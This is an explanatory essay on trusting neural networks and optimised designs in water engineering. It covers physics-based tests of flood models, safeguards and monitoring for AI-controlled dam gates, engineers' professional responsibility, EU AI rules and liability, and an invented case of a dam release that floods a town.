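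This account suits engineering better than London's comparison with drugs because it doesn't require a trial on thousands of similar patients. It also suggests that, although every aquifer and well field is unique, a design method can build a record across many sites, as a surgeon can across different patients. If a few dozen clean-up sites used such designs and reported what happened to the pollution, engineers would have the kind of evidence London asks for. So far they have very little of it beyond Wurtsmith.

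How much an explanation matters therefore depends mainly on how closely the tests resemble the conditions of use. The amplifier is tested in nearly the same conditions it will be used in, so insisting on an explanation would delay a useful product for little gain in safety. But for a dam in an extreme flood, a good record in ordinary years is weak evidence because the conditions are so different. Rudin's position seems stronger there, to the extent that a readable model lets people judge how it will behave in a flood nobody has seen.

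### What Manning's formula has

Engineers have long used formulas that they couldn't fully explain. The best-known example in hydrology is the one the Irish engineer Robert Manning presented in 1889 for the speed of water in an open channel:

V = (1/n) × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2)

V is the average speed in metres per second and S is the slope. R is the area of the water's cross-section divided by the length of bed and bank the water touches. The roughness, n, is about 0.013 for concrete and 0.03 for a clean natural stream.

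Suppose a channel is 10 metres wide and 2 metres deep and drops one metre per kilometre. R is then 20/14, or 1.43. With n at 0.03, the water moves at 1.34 metres per second and the channel carries about 27 cubic metres per second. If weeds raise n to 0.04, it carries only 20.

The exponent of 2/3 in Manning's formula came from fitting measurements, much as a network's weights do. Gioia and Bombardelli derived it from a theory of turbulence only in 2002, in *Scaling and Similarity in Rough Channel Flows*. Engineers had by then used the formula for over a century to design canals, drains and flood defences. Anyone who thinks engineers should never rely on what they can't explain has to say why those engineers were wrong to use it.

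Manning's formula has only three inputs, though, and an engineer can see how each one acts. Rougher channels slow the water and steeper ones speed it up, whatever the other values are. A network may not behave so regularly; the LSTMs that predicted more flow after a warm spell are an example.

Engineers also know roughly where Manning's formula works. It suits steady, turbulent flow over a rough bed, and does badly in steep mountain streams where the boulders are nearly as tall as the water is deep. Such limits are much harder to find for a network. Trying ten values of each of Manning's inputs takes 1,000 calculations, while a network with ten inputs would need ten billion. Even if every input is within the range of the training data, the combination may be new. A surrogate for a single site comes closest to having a known range, because the engineers chose its training runs and can add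 more wherever they have doubts.

A long record of use is the hardest thing for a neural network to acquire. Engineers in many countries have used Manning's formula for generations, so they could learn from one another's failures. In 1967 the US Geological Survey published photographs of 50 stream channels with the measured value of n, the formula's roughness coefficient, for each, so that newcomers could compare a river with the pictures. Hydrologists have used neural networks since the early 1990s, but rarely the same one. Developers retrain them for each site or replace them with better versions, as Google did with its global flood model, and the new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't. A forecasting agency could keep one version unchanged for ten years and publish its errors, but it would miss ten years of improvements.

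## How can such a design be checked before lives depend on it?

Engineers trust Manning's formula because of its long record of use. A neural network seldom has such a record, so they have to look for its mistakes in other ways. They can check a design in a second model, test it on unfamiliar rivers or many possible versions of the ground, and limit what it can do and monitor it once it is running. Each check misses errors that another can catch. Years of good performance are weak evidence that a dam will withstand an extreme flood, so the dam also needs a safeguard that works when the network fails.

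### Running the winner through the full model

The first check is to run the finished design in the process-based model, which shows whether the surrogate rated it too highly. This won't reveal an error in the aquifer map or a badly written constraint, because both models rely on the same map and their results have to meet the same constraint.

Some models also ignore what a design changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, simulated irrigation that took 380 mm of water out of an invented river basin over ten years. Of the 27 models they could score, most of them process-based, 20 showed no change in any part of the water balance. An engineer who used one of these 20 to check a plan for taking water from a basin would find every plan harmless. Before relying on the full model, engineers should confirm that it responds to the kind of change they are planning, for example by simulating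 a pumping test already run in the field.

### Rivers and years kept out of training

Testing a network on data held back from training reveals whether it has memorized its examples. The choice of data determines what other faults the test can detect. If developers hold back random days, the training data still include the days before and after each one, and river flow often changes little overnight. Holding back whole years better tests how the network will do on the same river in future, and holding back whole rivers shows how it might do on rivers without a gauge.

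For flood warnings, developers can also leave the largest floods out of the training data and test the model on them. Frame and colleagues did this in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022). Compared with two traditional models, their LSTMs stayed relatively accurate on extreme floods even when the training data contained none. Li and colleagues cite the same paper when they say that networks tend to lose more accuracy than well-calibrated process-based models on events beyond their record. Both statements can be true, because a network can lose more accuracy than a traditional model and still make the better predictions.

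Even a long record covers few of the conditions that might occur on a river. Li and colleagues consider six quantities, such as rain, temperature and soil moisture, and divide each into ten levels. That gives a million combinations, but 40 years of daily records contain 14,610 days, which can cover at most 1.5% of them. This figure overstates the problem because many combinations, such as deep snow in a heat wave, hardly ever occur, but some of the missing ones are the storms that flood forecasters worry about.

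A good score on held-back data can also hide a basic fault. Li and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same river record. One conserved water, and the other had an unreported loss of 15%. The first scored 0.97 and the second 0.93 on the Nash-Sutcliffe scale, where anything above 0.75 is very good under a common guideline.

### Does the model obey physics?

HydroTuring, released in November 2026, is a set of 37 tests, called probes, for faults of this kind. Twenty-four concern the conservation of water, 7 the conservation of energy and 6 the momentum of flowing water. In most probes, a program generates weather for an invented basin of 250 square kilometres, runs a model on it and checks whether the output is physically possible. In 18, the program also changes something, such as the size of one storm, and compares the runs.

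Li and colleagues also tested the probes. Models that obey the relevant law exactly had to pass, and 59 models with deliberate faults had to fail. One faulty model, which capped runoff at 25 mm a day, passed the extreme-rain probe in 4 of 10 sets of random weather. Because a single set could miss the fault, the probe uses three, and a model has to pass on all of them.

The developers ran the probes on 32 models. One was an LSTM whose weights anyone can download, from the line of models behind Google's 2024 flood forecasts. It passed 5 of the 11 probes they could score.

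| Test | What the LSTM did | What the probe required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times its size | 7% of the added rain ran off (35 of 526 mm) | At least 10% | Failed |
| Two years without rain | Flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day | A steady decline | Failed |
| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Later runoff was 0.18 mm a day lower than without the rain | Never lower | Failed |
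| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain | At most 5% | Failed |
| Air 3 °C warmer | Runoff fell by 0.088 mm per extra mm of evaporative demand | At least 0.10 mm | Failed |
| Same weather in hourly instead of daily steps | Runoff differed by 73.8% of the rain | At most 10% | Failed |
| Storm added on one day | Nothing changed before the storm | No earlier change | Passed |
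| Three years of constant weather | Flow settled | Flow settles within 1% | Passed |
| Ten years of weather | 34% of the rain ran off | Between 12% and 105% | Passed |
| 60 mm storm on wet and on dry ground | 16.4 mm more ran off the wet ground | At least 1.2 mm more | Passed |
| Same weather on a larger basin | Same depth of runoff | Same depth | Passed |

The result for added rain is the strangest, but the error is small, at 0.18 mm a day, or about half a cubic metre per second over the whole basin. The result for very large storms matters more for flood warnings. The soil in the invented basin can hold only 320 mm, so it could not have absorbed 526 mm of added rain, yet in the LSTM's predictions almost none of that water reached the river. In an exact model, 56 to 100% of it did. A network with a ceiling on its output would be expected to respond as the LSTM did.

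Two of the failures are less serious. In the warming probe, runoff changed in the right direction every time, and the change was large enough in two of the five sets of weather. The hourly failure happened because the network has no input for the length of a time step and treated each hourly rate as a whole day's rain. HydroTuring doesn't score this probe for models that accept only daily data, so the failure arguably shouldn't count against a daily model.

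Li and colleagues caution that they tested the released weights with an adapter, a small program that translates the test data into the model's inputs, rather than Google's full operational system. The adapter had to estimate some inputs, such as air pressure, and gave the LSTM the properties of a roughly average basin. Such choices can affect the results. In an early test of another model, a different value for one basin property changed two verdicts. A network trained on real rivers may also fail in an invented basin because the basin is unlike any in its training data. Operators need to know about that weakness too, but it doesn't prove that the network breaks physical laws on real rivers.

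### How did the process-based models score?

The 22 process-based models passed 76% of the probes they could be scored on, and the seven AI models passed 74%. Six of the AI models have built-in stores of water, and five of those six are versions of one network saved at different points in its training. Together, the six also passed 76%, while the LSTM, the only AI model without such stores, passed 45%. The near-tie is therefore mainly between process-based models and networks that share part of their structure. A single LSTM, scored on 11 probes, is too little evidence to rank LSTMs in general.

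The process-based models varied widely. mHM passed 21 of the 22 probes, while Raven passed 7. HYPE put 363 mm of water into soil that could hold 320. The Xinanjiang model kept its water balance within the 5% limit over ten years but exceeded the limit in 133 of 1,316 individual storms. Equations written by a hydrologist do not guarantee sensible results, so checking a network against a process-based model is useful only if someone has checked that model too.

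Building a law into a network guarantees only that law. All five saved versions of a network designed to conserve water lost less than 0.001% of it, but each still failed two to six probes. In four of them, a storm on wet ground produced less runoff than the same storm on dry ground, or barely more. More training didn't reliably help. The version saved after 27 rounds failed two probes, and the one saved after 2,707 failed six. Developers could therefore run the probes on each saved version and choose one that does well on both the probes and real rivers.

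Of the combinations of model and probe, 49% have no score, mostly because the models do not output the necessary quantities. The LSTM outputs only flow, so nobody can tell from its output whether it loses water. An agency buying a forecasting model could require the supplier to report soil water and evaporation as well. A model can pass every probe and still predict a particular river badly, so Li and colleagues recommend the probes in addition to the usual scores.

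### A hundred versions of the ground

Many different maps of the sand and clay at a clean-up site would fit the same borehole measurements. Engineers can generate 100 such maps, simulate the design on each, and require that

(number of versions in which the design meets every constraint) ÷ 100 ≥ 0.95

A design that passes is more robust, meaning that it is more likely to work when the real ground differs from the main model.

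In an invented example, a design fails if the ground is less than 85% as permeable as the model assumes, which is about the margin of the fragile strategy at Umatilla. Suppose the logarithm of the true permeability is normally distributed around the modelled value with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is modest for an aquifer. The chance of failure is then

P(Z < ln 0.85 ÷ 0.3) = P(Z < −0.54) = 0.29

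where Z is a standard normal variable. The design would fail in about 29 of the 100 versions. To cut this to five, it would have to keep working at 61% of the modelled permeability, perhaps with another well or a longer clean-up.

Engineers can also have the search look for the cheapest design that works on at least 95 of the 100 maps. This takes up to 100 times as many simulations, which is a good reason to use a surrogate. But the search may find a design that suits those 100 maps better than others like them, so the engineers should test it on 100 new ones. If it works on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 3% of maps generated in the same way.

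The last condition matters because all the maps share the modellers' assumptions. ITRC's *Life Cycle Optimization Framework for Pump and Treat Systems*, guidance from a US group that includes state regulators, notes that designers may not know every source of pollution at a site when they start. If nobody suspects a second leaking tank, none of the 100 maps will include it.

### How much margin is enough?

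A safety margin is simpler. Instead of requiring the predicted pollution to stay below the legal limit, the engineers require

predicted concentration ≤ limit − m

where m covers the likely error. The network's average error is too small a value for m once a search has picked the design. A better value comes from running the full model on designs that the search has rated as just acceptable and looking at the largest errors. The ground's uncertainty has to come on top of that.

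A margin helps only if the engineers know which direction is safe. Extra pumping usually removes more pollution, but it can also draw the plume towards clean ground. Keeping more of a reservoir empty reduces the risk from floods but leaves less water for a drought. Margins also don't prevent harm that nobody measures. At Tooele, a stricter limit along the lines where pollution was checked would not have stopped it from going around them.

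### Putting limits on a controller

A network that controls pumps or gates keeps making new decisions after it has been checked. Operators can first run it disconnected from the equipment and compare its choices with their own. This reveals odd commands in ordinary weather, but not what those commands would have caused. When operators connect the network, they can put a conventional safeguard between it and the equipment, as in the rooftop-tank study.

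Engineers call this kind of protection functional safety. A familiar example is a float switch that stops a pump before a tank overflows. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a report by two international standards bodies, covers three ways in which AI can be involved:

- AI carries out part of the safety function itself.
- A safety function without AI protects equipment that AI controls.
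- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The second arrangement suits pumps and gates best, because engineers can test the safeguard without understanding the network. The safeguard stops a forbidden command regardless of why the network issued it, but it doesn't stop a harmful series of permitted commands, such as releasing slightly too little water every day for a month. It also fails if it relies on a broken gauge.

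A fixed limit can even be dangerous. Suppose the network at Folsom Reservoir may never release more water than the river below can safely take, and a storm brings in 5,000 cubic metres per second more than that. Even with three fifths of the reservoir empty at the start, it would be full in about 40 hours. The gates would then have to release more than the river can safely take to keep water from flowing over the top of the dam. The safeguard therefore needs a rule for when to lift the limit, and that rule needs as much testing as the network.

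The gates also have to work. The *Dam Surveillance Guide* from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD) describes it as vital that operators can open and close them whenever necessary and that they otherwise stay in position. It recommends regular tests throughout a dam's life.

The 2024 ISO/IEC report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is planned in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's notice about the first part, engineers are to use the requirements together with existing functional-safety standards. The third part was still a committee draft when comments closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Makers of road vehicles have had their own specification, ISO's *Road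 vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), since December 2024. The ISO/IEC documents cover many industries, so a dam owner still has to work out how they apply to a spillway gate.

### Watching the finished system

Dams carry instruments that measure movement, leakage and water pressure. Engineers use a model to predict each reading from conditions such as the reservoir level and the season, and look at the difference

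d = measured value − predicted value

ICOLD suggests calculating the standard deviation s of these differences over two or three normal years and examining any reading where d exceeds 2s in either direction. If the differences are normally distributed, about 5% of the readings from a healthy dam will exceed this limit. A dam with 100 instruments read daily would then produce about five false signals a day. A limit of 3s would reduce that to about one every four days, but staff would take longer to notice a real change. ICOLD therefore treats a signal from one instrument as a probable equipment fault, and calls for a thorough check when several instruments give signals repeatedly.

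Neural networks can make these predictions, but the guide, which dates from the 2010s, describes them as mainly a possible future alternative. It says dam engineers should validate the networks' results, and calls "complete reliance on 'black box' solutions" inadvisable. It also points out that any model based on past readings is unavailable when a reservoir first fills, the most critical phase in a dam's life. For that period, engineers need predictions from a physical model, with wide limits because they don't yet know the materials well. This advice covers only networks that interpret measurements, not those that operate gates.

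Nogara and Bolzon (2026), in *AI contribution to the monitoring and safety assessment of dams*, found that the number of papers on the subject rose sharply after 2020. More complicated methods don't always predict better. For a course at ICOLD's 2022 meeting in Marseille, Rosin-Corre (2022), in *Introduction to Machine Learning Methods*, compared a neural network with two other learning methods and the usual regression on data from three dams. She held back the last three years of data for testing, and the network did not give the best predictions for any of the dams. For the movement of one dam, all four methods explained about 90% of the variation, yet one of them found almost no effect of ageing. Engineers want to detect ageing, so a good fit is not enough here either.

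ICOLD's website now lists a newer guide, Bulletin 210, on diagnosing a dam's behaviour from such data. According to the Canadian Dam Association's *News from ICOLD*, a draft was open for comment until December 15, 2025, as was a second draft on the quality of monitoring data.

Monitoring can miss slow damage. Bolzon (2026) notes that the first effects of damage can look like measurement error. If staff retrain the network every year on the latest readings, it may also learn to treat a slowly growing leak as normal, and the alarm will never sound. They can avoid this by keeping an old version and comparing the two.

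At a clean-up site, monitoring can lead directly to a better design. ITRC advises operators to change wells and pumping rates as the plume changes. US Superfund clean-ups are formally reviewed every five years to check whether they still protect people and the environment, but ITRC warns that this may not be often enough. Operators also have to keep measuring after they switch off the pumps, because contaminant concentrations can rise again.

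### What do fifty quiet years prove?

Suppose a dam's control policy has the same chance p of causing a failure in every year, independently of other years. The chance of N years without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

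For 50 clean years, p is 5.8%, so the record shows only that the policy fails less often than about once in 17 years. Showing that it fails less often than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 clean years.

Engineers may design a large dam to withstand a flood that comes once in 10,000 years on average. This gives an idea of the safety they aim for, though it measures how rare the flood is, not how often the dam fails. The chance that such a flood will occur and test the policy during 50 years of operation is only 0.5%.

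Combining the records of many dams helps less than it seems to. A thousand dams would collect 30,000 years of operation in 30 years, but only if they all used the same policy under comparable conditions. Their records also aren't independent, because one large storm can hit many dams at once. And if the developers retrain the network, strictly speaking the count starts again.

Simulation can fill part of the gap, because engineers don't have to wait for a flood. They can break the problem into

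yearly failure rate = (severe floods per year) × (share that the policy mishandles) × (share of those in which the backup also fails)

If a severe flood comes once in 100 years and the policy handles 300 different simulated ones correctly, the same 3/N rule puts the share it mishandles below 1%. Multiplying that share by the flood's frequency gives less than one failure in 10,000 years from such floods, even without a backup. This takes 300 well-chosen tests instead of 30,000 years. But the 1% applies only to floods like the simulated ones. If real floods are different, or if a forecasting network that feeds the policy cannot predict flows that high, the policy might mishandle every one of them.

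A backup protects against that possibility. Even if the network mishandles every severe flood, a conventional safeguard that fails in one case out of 100 keeps the yearly failure rate at 0.01 × 1 × 0.01, again one in 10,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's performance, but it requires the safeguard to be independent of the network. If both use the same water-level gauge or the same power line, one fault can disable them together, and multiplying the two shares is wrong.

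The safeguard is also much easier to test. Engineers can't produce an extreme flood, but they can raise a float switch 300 times and see whether the gate opens. If it opens every time, its failure rate is probably below 1% under the test conditions. Engineers should therefore run some of the tests with the mains power off and the water high against the gate.

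## Who answers for a design that nobody can explain?

Even a well-tested design with a good safeguard carries some risk, and somebody has to accept that risk on the public's behalf. In North America, a licensed engineer usually does this by signing and sealing the design. The engineer thereby vouches for how they worked as well as for the result, which is awkward when a computer found the design and nobody knows why it works.

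### What does the signature promise?

The legal term is responsible charge. The model law of NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, defines it as "direct control and personal supervision" of the engineering work, according to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Under NSPE's own definition, the engineer must take part from conception to completion, so checking the finished drawings is not enough.

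States write their own rules on responsible charge. Under North Carolina's rule, as summarized in *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to change or reject it while it is in progress and answer questions about the engineering decisions. The state's licensing board holds engineers fully responsible however much AI helped, according to its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers must also keep their calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs to demonstrate responsible charge.

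Most of these duties concern control. The duty to answer questions comes closest to a duty to explain, and its difficulty depends on the question. An engineer who designed a clean-up with a surrogate model and a genetic algorithm can say which locations the search could use, which limits it had to respect, how the winning design scored in the full model and how wrong that model could be before the design fails. The engineer may not know why a well at one location works better than a well 50 metres away, but an engineer who worked by trial and error often doesn't know that either. Responsible charge therefore seems achievable for a well field, provided the engineer set up the problem and checked the result.

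A control policy is harder to answer for. If a reviewer asks what the network will do in a flood larger than any in its training data, "I don't know" is not an acceptable answer. The engineer would have to show that a safeguard keeps people safe whatever the network does, or decline to sign off on the design.

### An ethics case about groundwater

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considered an environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired and who used AI to draft a report on a contaminant. The engineer also used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare plans for changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

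The board decided that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output. It compared AI to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and understand the output before accepting it.

A search for a well field fits the first part of this comparison well, since engineers write its constraints. But an engineer who wants to know why a well has moved can ask an intern, while a genetic algorithm provides only the scores. The case doesn't settle whether the engineer must understand only what the design does or also why the tool chose it. The plans contained ordinary errors that a careful check would have caught, so the board didn't have to consider a design that passes every check and still puzzles the person signing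 it.

The board has held much the same view for decades. In a 1990 case it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design if they had directed the work. In a 1998 case it objected to an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as making highway design a matter of pointing and clicking, and then offered design services in a field where he or she had no experience.

The board is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it says that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but it concludes that there is no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it. Engineers working on a dam or a clean-up should probably tell the client anyway, because an owner who doesn't know a network is involved can't plan to monitor it.

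The American Society of Civil Engineers also holds the engineer responsible. Its *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement, but it doesn't specify what the engineer has to know about the AI before signing.

### A stricter rule in British Columbia

Engineers and Geoscientists BC, which licenses both professions in British Columbia, comes much closer to requiring an explanation. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) advises professionals not to rely on AI output where people's safety or the environment is at stake, unless they understand the "underlying processes and reasoning" behind it. Ontario's engineering regulator has adopted the advisory as a guideline.

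A strict reading would rule out basing a flood warning on an LSTM, since even its developers can't explain a particular forecast. It might also rule out a clean-up design found by a genetic algorithm. A more lenient reading would require professionals to understand the method, its training data and its limits.

The rest of the advisory fits the lenient reading better. It tells professionals to find out whether the supplier has validated the tool, consider how to validate it for their own application, and run test cases. These precautions are most useful for a tool whose reasoning people can't fully follow. But the sentence refers to the reasoning behind the output, so the strict reading remains possible, and an engineer facing a disciplinary panel could not count on the lenient one.

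The advisory also lists questions for professionals, including whether they could have produced the same result by conventional methods. At Umatilla, an experienced consultancy did not find the winning design by hand, although hydrologists could explain it afterwards. A professional who answers "no" should therefore check the design further, but that answer isn't a good reason to reject it.

The advice on records is more concrete:

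- Professionals may need to note the make and version of the tool and record the inputs and outputs of their tests.
- If the tool keeps learning while in use, they may have to validate its output every time.
- They must keep project records for at least ten years after the project ends, or after a document used in continuing work goes out of use.
- If their risk assessment rates the work as high-risk, a separate professional must review it independently.

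The advisory covers people who use someone else's AI but not those who develop their own, as the Livermore researchers did. In its position statement on AI, NSPE argues that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure, and it names water as one of the critical fields. If this proposal became law, it would be a large change for technology companies that forecast floods, because most of their developers don't need an engineering licence.

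### When do the European rules start?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the AI system itself. It classes some uses as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, document the design, make human oversight possible and build in automatic logs. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

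| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in water and energy supply |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, and matching requirements for machinery |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

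As of December 2026, nobody running a dam or waterworks in the EU has to meet the high-risk duties yet. Systems in use before December 2, 2027 will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. A private company could install a network in November 2027 and leave it unchanged for decades without having to comply. This gives owners a reason to avoid improvements. It also isn't clear whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant change.

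The 2026 law also changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimization, with no bearing on safety, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties by advertising a gate controller only as a way to earn more from hydropower.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class on May 19, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of high-risk systems: an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system, a program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, and a program that connects water levels to the management of locks. It excludes a program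 that only warns power-grid operators about possible outages, because people can then decide what to do.

None of the examples is a dam, but a network that opens the gates of a drinking-water reservoir would probably be high-risk, because a wrong command could drown people. A dam built only to hold back floods supplies neither water nor electricity, so its network might fall outside this category even though the danger is the same. A flood forecast that people review before acting resembles the grid warning and may also fall outside. However, the law firm ADVANT Nctm notes in *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that under the draft, human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

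### Software as a defective product

Flood victims can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, since the AI Act doesn't provide it. The revised directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the dam's own computers or over the internet. The 1985 directive left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity.

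Under the directive, a resident whose house floods has to prove that the software was defective, that he or she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the software company was careless. With a neural network, the defect and the causal link could be very hard to prove, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the resident shows that it is likely. These rules reduce the advantage a company gains in court from a network that nobody can explain.

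A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak if a simulated flood would have exposed the defect.

The directive protects only individuals, and it excludes property used solely for business. The owner of a flooded factory or town hall would have to sue under national law and usually prove negligence. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made such claims easier to prove.

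The two EU laws also set mismatched time limits. A resident can generally bring a product claim up to ten years after the software reached the market, but the AI Act only requires suppliers and operators to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. An operator that deleted its logs after a year could have complied with the AI Act and still be unable to show what its network did.

### A release that floods a town

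In this invented case, a private company in the EU runs a dam that supplies drinking water and electricity. The river below can safely carry 400 cubic metres per second. A neural network uses a public agency's inflow forecast to set how much water the dam releases, and staff can override its decisions.

One night the reservoir has room for another 25 million cubic metres. The agency, which also uses a neural network, forecasts an inflow of 500 cubic metres per second for 12 hours. The dam's network sets the release at 100 to save water. On the forecast this looks safe:

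(500 − 100) × 43,200 seconds = 17.3 million cubic metres

But the actual inflow is 900. The reservoir fills in 8.7 hours, and for the remaining 3.3 hours the dam has to pass all 900 downstream, which is more than twice what the river can carry, so the town floods. Releasing 400 from the start would have prevented the flood, because the reservoir would have taken in only 21.6 million cubic metres.

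**The operator** would have to show what its staff knew and when. If they had raised the release to 400 within a little over three hours, there would still have been room for the water. If the gauge showed 900 in the first hour, an alarm sounded and nobody acted, the company would have a poor defence. If the gauge had failed, or the screen showed only the network's recommendation, the people who designed the control room would bear more responsibility. Guidance published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advises utilities that use AI in control systems to keep people involved in decisions and to build in fail-safes. The guidance isn't binding on this company, but a court could use it as evidence of good practice.

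**The signing engineer** approved the network for use. A release of 100 would have been safe for any steady inflow up to

100 + 25,000,000 ÷ 43,200 = 679 cubic metres per second

so the network's choice allowed for an inflow 36% above the forecast. The engineer would have to show how often the agency's forecasts had been further off than that, and that the tests had included such errors. If one forecast in 20 had been, the engineer should have required a bigger margin. Neither question requires an explanation of the network's weights, but an engineer who had never asked how the network behaves when the forecast is wrong could hardly claim responsible charge.

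**The software supplier** would have to produce its test results, its instructions and a history of its updates. It might show that it had told the operator to use the network only with forecasts of a certain accuracy. Under the new directive, residents could claim against the supplier without proving carelessness if the software reached the market after December 9, 2026. The supplier would also be responsible for any update that had made the network hold back more water.

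**The forecaster** was wrong by 400 cubic metres per second, but that doesn't necessarily make it negligent. The agency would have to show that its method was reasonable and that it had published the method's usual errors and passed on the uncertainty. If its forecast included a realistic chance of 900 cubic metres per second and the dam's network used only the middle value, the fault lies with whoever connected the two systems. The product directive excludes information as such, so the published forecast probably doesn't count as a product, even if the program behind it does.

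The court would also ask whether a person had reviewed the forecast. At Britain's Met Office, Ramsdale (2026), in *Beyond the forecast*, addresses "why human expertise still matters in the age of AI". *Community HydroAgent* describes a program that stops for an expert's approval after judging the coming flood, after choosing the settings for its process-based model, and after updating the forecast with new data. Each step also leaves a file that others can inspect later. The agency could use such files to show whether its forecaster had questioned the 500 or simply passed it on.

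**The regulator** would have to show that it had examined the tests before allowing the network to run and had followed up any warnings. Making a regulator pay damages is difficult in many countries, so the regulator would more likely answer to a public inquiry.

To divide the blame, investigators would have to replay the night with different releases and forecasts. They would need at least:

- the exact version of both networks, including the weights, since a retrained network might choose differently;
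- the forecast and gauge readings that the dam's network received, with their times;
- every command, alarm and override, and what the staff saw on their screens;
- the test results, the stated limits of use and the signed approvals.

With these records, investigators can find out what the network would have done with a correct forecast, even if nobody can say why it chose 100.

Where the dam is and who owns it can matter more than any of this evidence. The US government owns Folsom Dam, and a 1928 law protects the government from liability for floodwater damage, within limits that courts have since defined. Residents of Sacramento might therefore have no negligence claim against it.

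A dispute in Australia shows how hard these questions are even without a neural network. After Brisbane flooded in January 2011, thousands of people sued over releases from the Wivenhoe and Somerset dams. They argued that the engineers should have used rain forecasts to release water earlier. A court agreed in 2019. The state of Queensland and the company SunWater settled for A$440 million in 2021, but the dams' owner, Seqwater, won its appeal later that year. The courts disagreed about whether the engineers had been negligent, even after about seven years of litigation and with the engineers available to explain their decisions.

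Early disputes over AI will probably take at least as long. Canada's Association of Consulting Engineering Companies (ACEC) reports in *AI and Consulting Engineering Practice* that insurers are still watching to see what liabilities AI creates or removes. It expects future lawsuits to define them.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Someone may have to pay for the flood without deserving blame for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. He wrote that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do. The manufacturer or user of an ordinary machine can do this, but neither can when the machine learns, because its behaviour comes partly from its training and experience. He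 applied the argument to neural networks, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms, all of which engineers now use for water systems. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody may be fairly responsible for some of the harm they do.

The usual reply is that people are responsible for choosing to rely on the machine. Someone who keeps a tiger can predict that it may bite, even without knowing whom. Similarly, the engineer at the dam could have foreseen that the forecast would sometimes be badly wrong, though not a release of exactly 100 on that night. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that complicated technology doesn't inevitably create a gap in responsibility. Whether one arises depends on how people decide to divide up the responsibility.

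The reply works well for the invented dam. The flood followed from a thin safety margin, which anyone could have calculated beforehand without knowing how the network worked. The reply works less well if everyone did what they should. Suppose the engineer had tested thousands of floods and forecast errors, an independent reviewer had agreed, the safeguard had worked as designed, and the network still failed in a way no reasonable test would have found. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame. But this can also happen at a dam without AI, when a flood exceeds the one it was designed for. The victims can still receive compensation through insurance or liability without fault. Matthias is right that such cases exist, but they should be much rarer than his argument suggests, because most failures of these systems are of a type someone could have tested for.

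A more common problem may be that the wrong person gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If the network at the dam produces a proposed release every hour, the staff approve 8,760 proposals a year, nearly all of them sensible. Engineers and Geoscientists BC warns that people may come to trust an AI system more than their own judgement, even without good reason. The operator on duty has the formal power to refuse a proposal, but has little time to decide and perhaps no information that would justify refusing.

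Putting most of the blame on that operator would be unfair, because the managers who set up the night shift and the engineer who approved the system had months to decide what the screen should show, when an alarm should sound and how far the network could depart from the ordinary rules. If they want the operator to be a real safeguard, they have to provide an independent inflow reading, clear authority to override the network, and practice using that authority.
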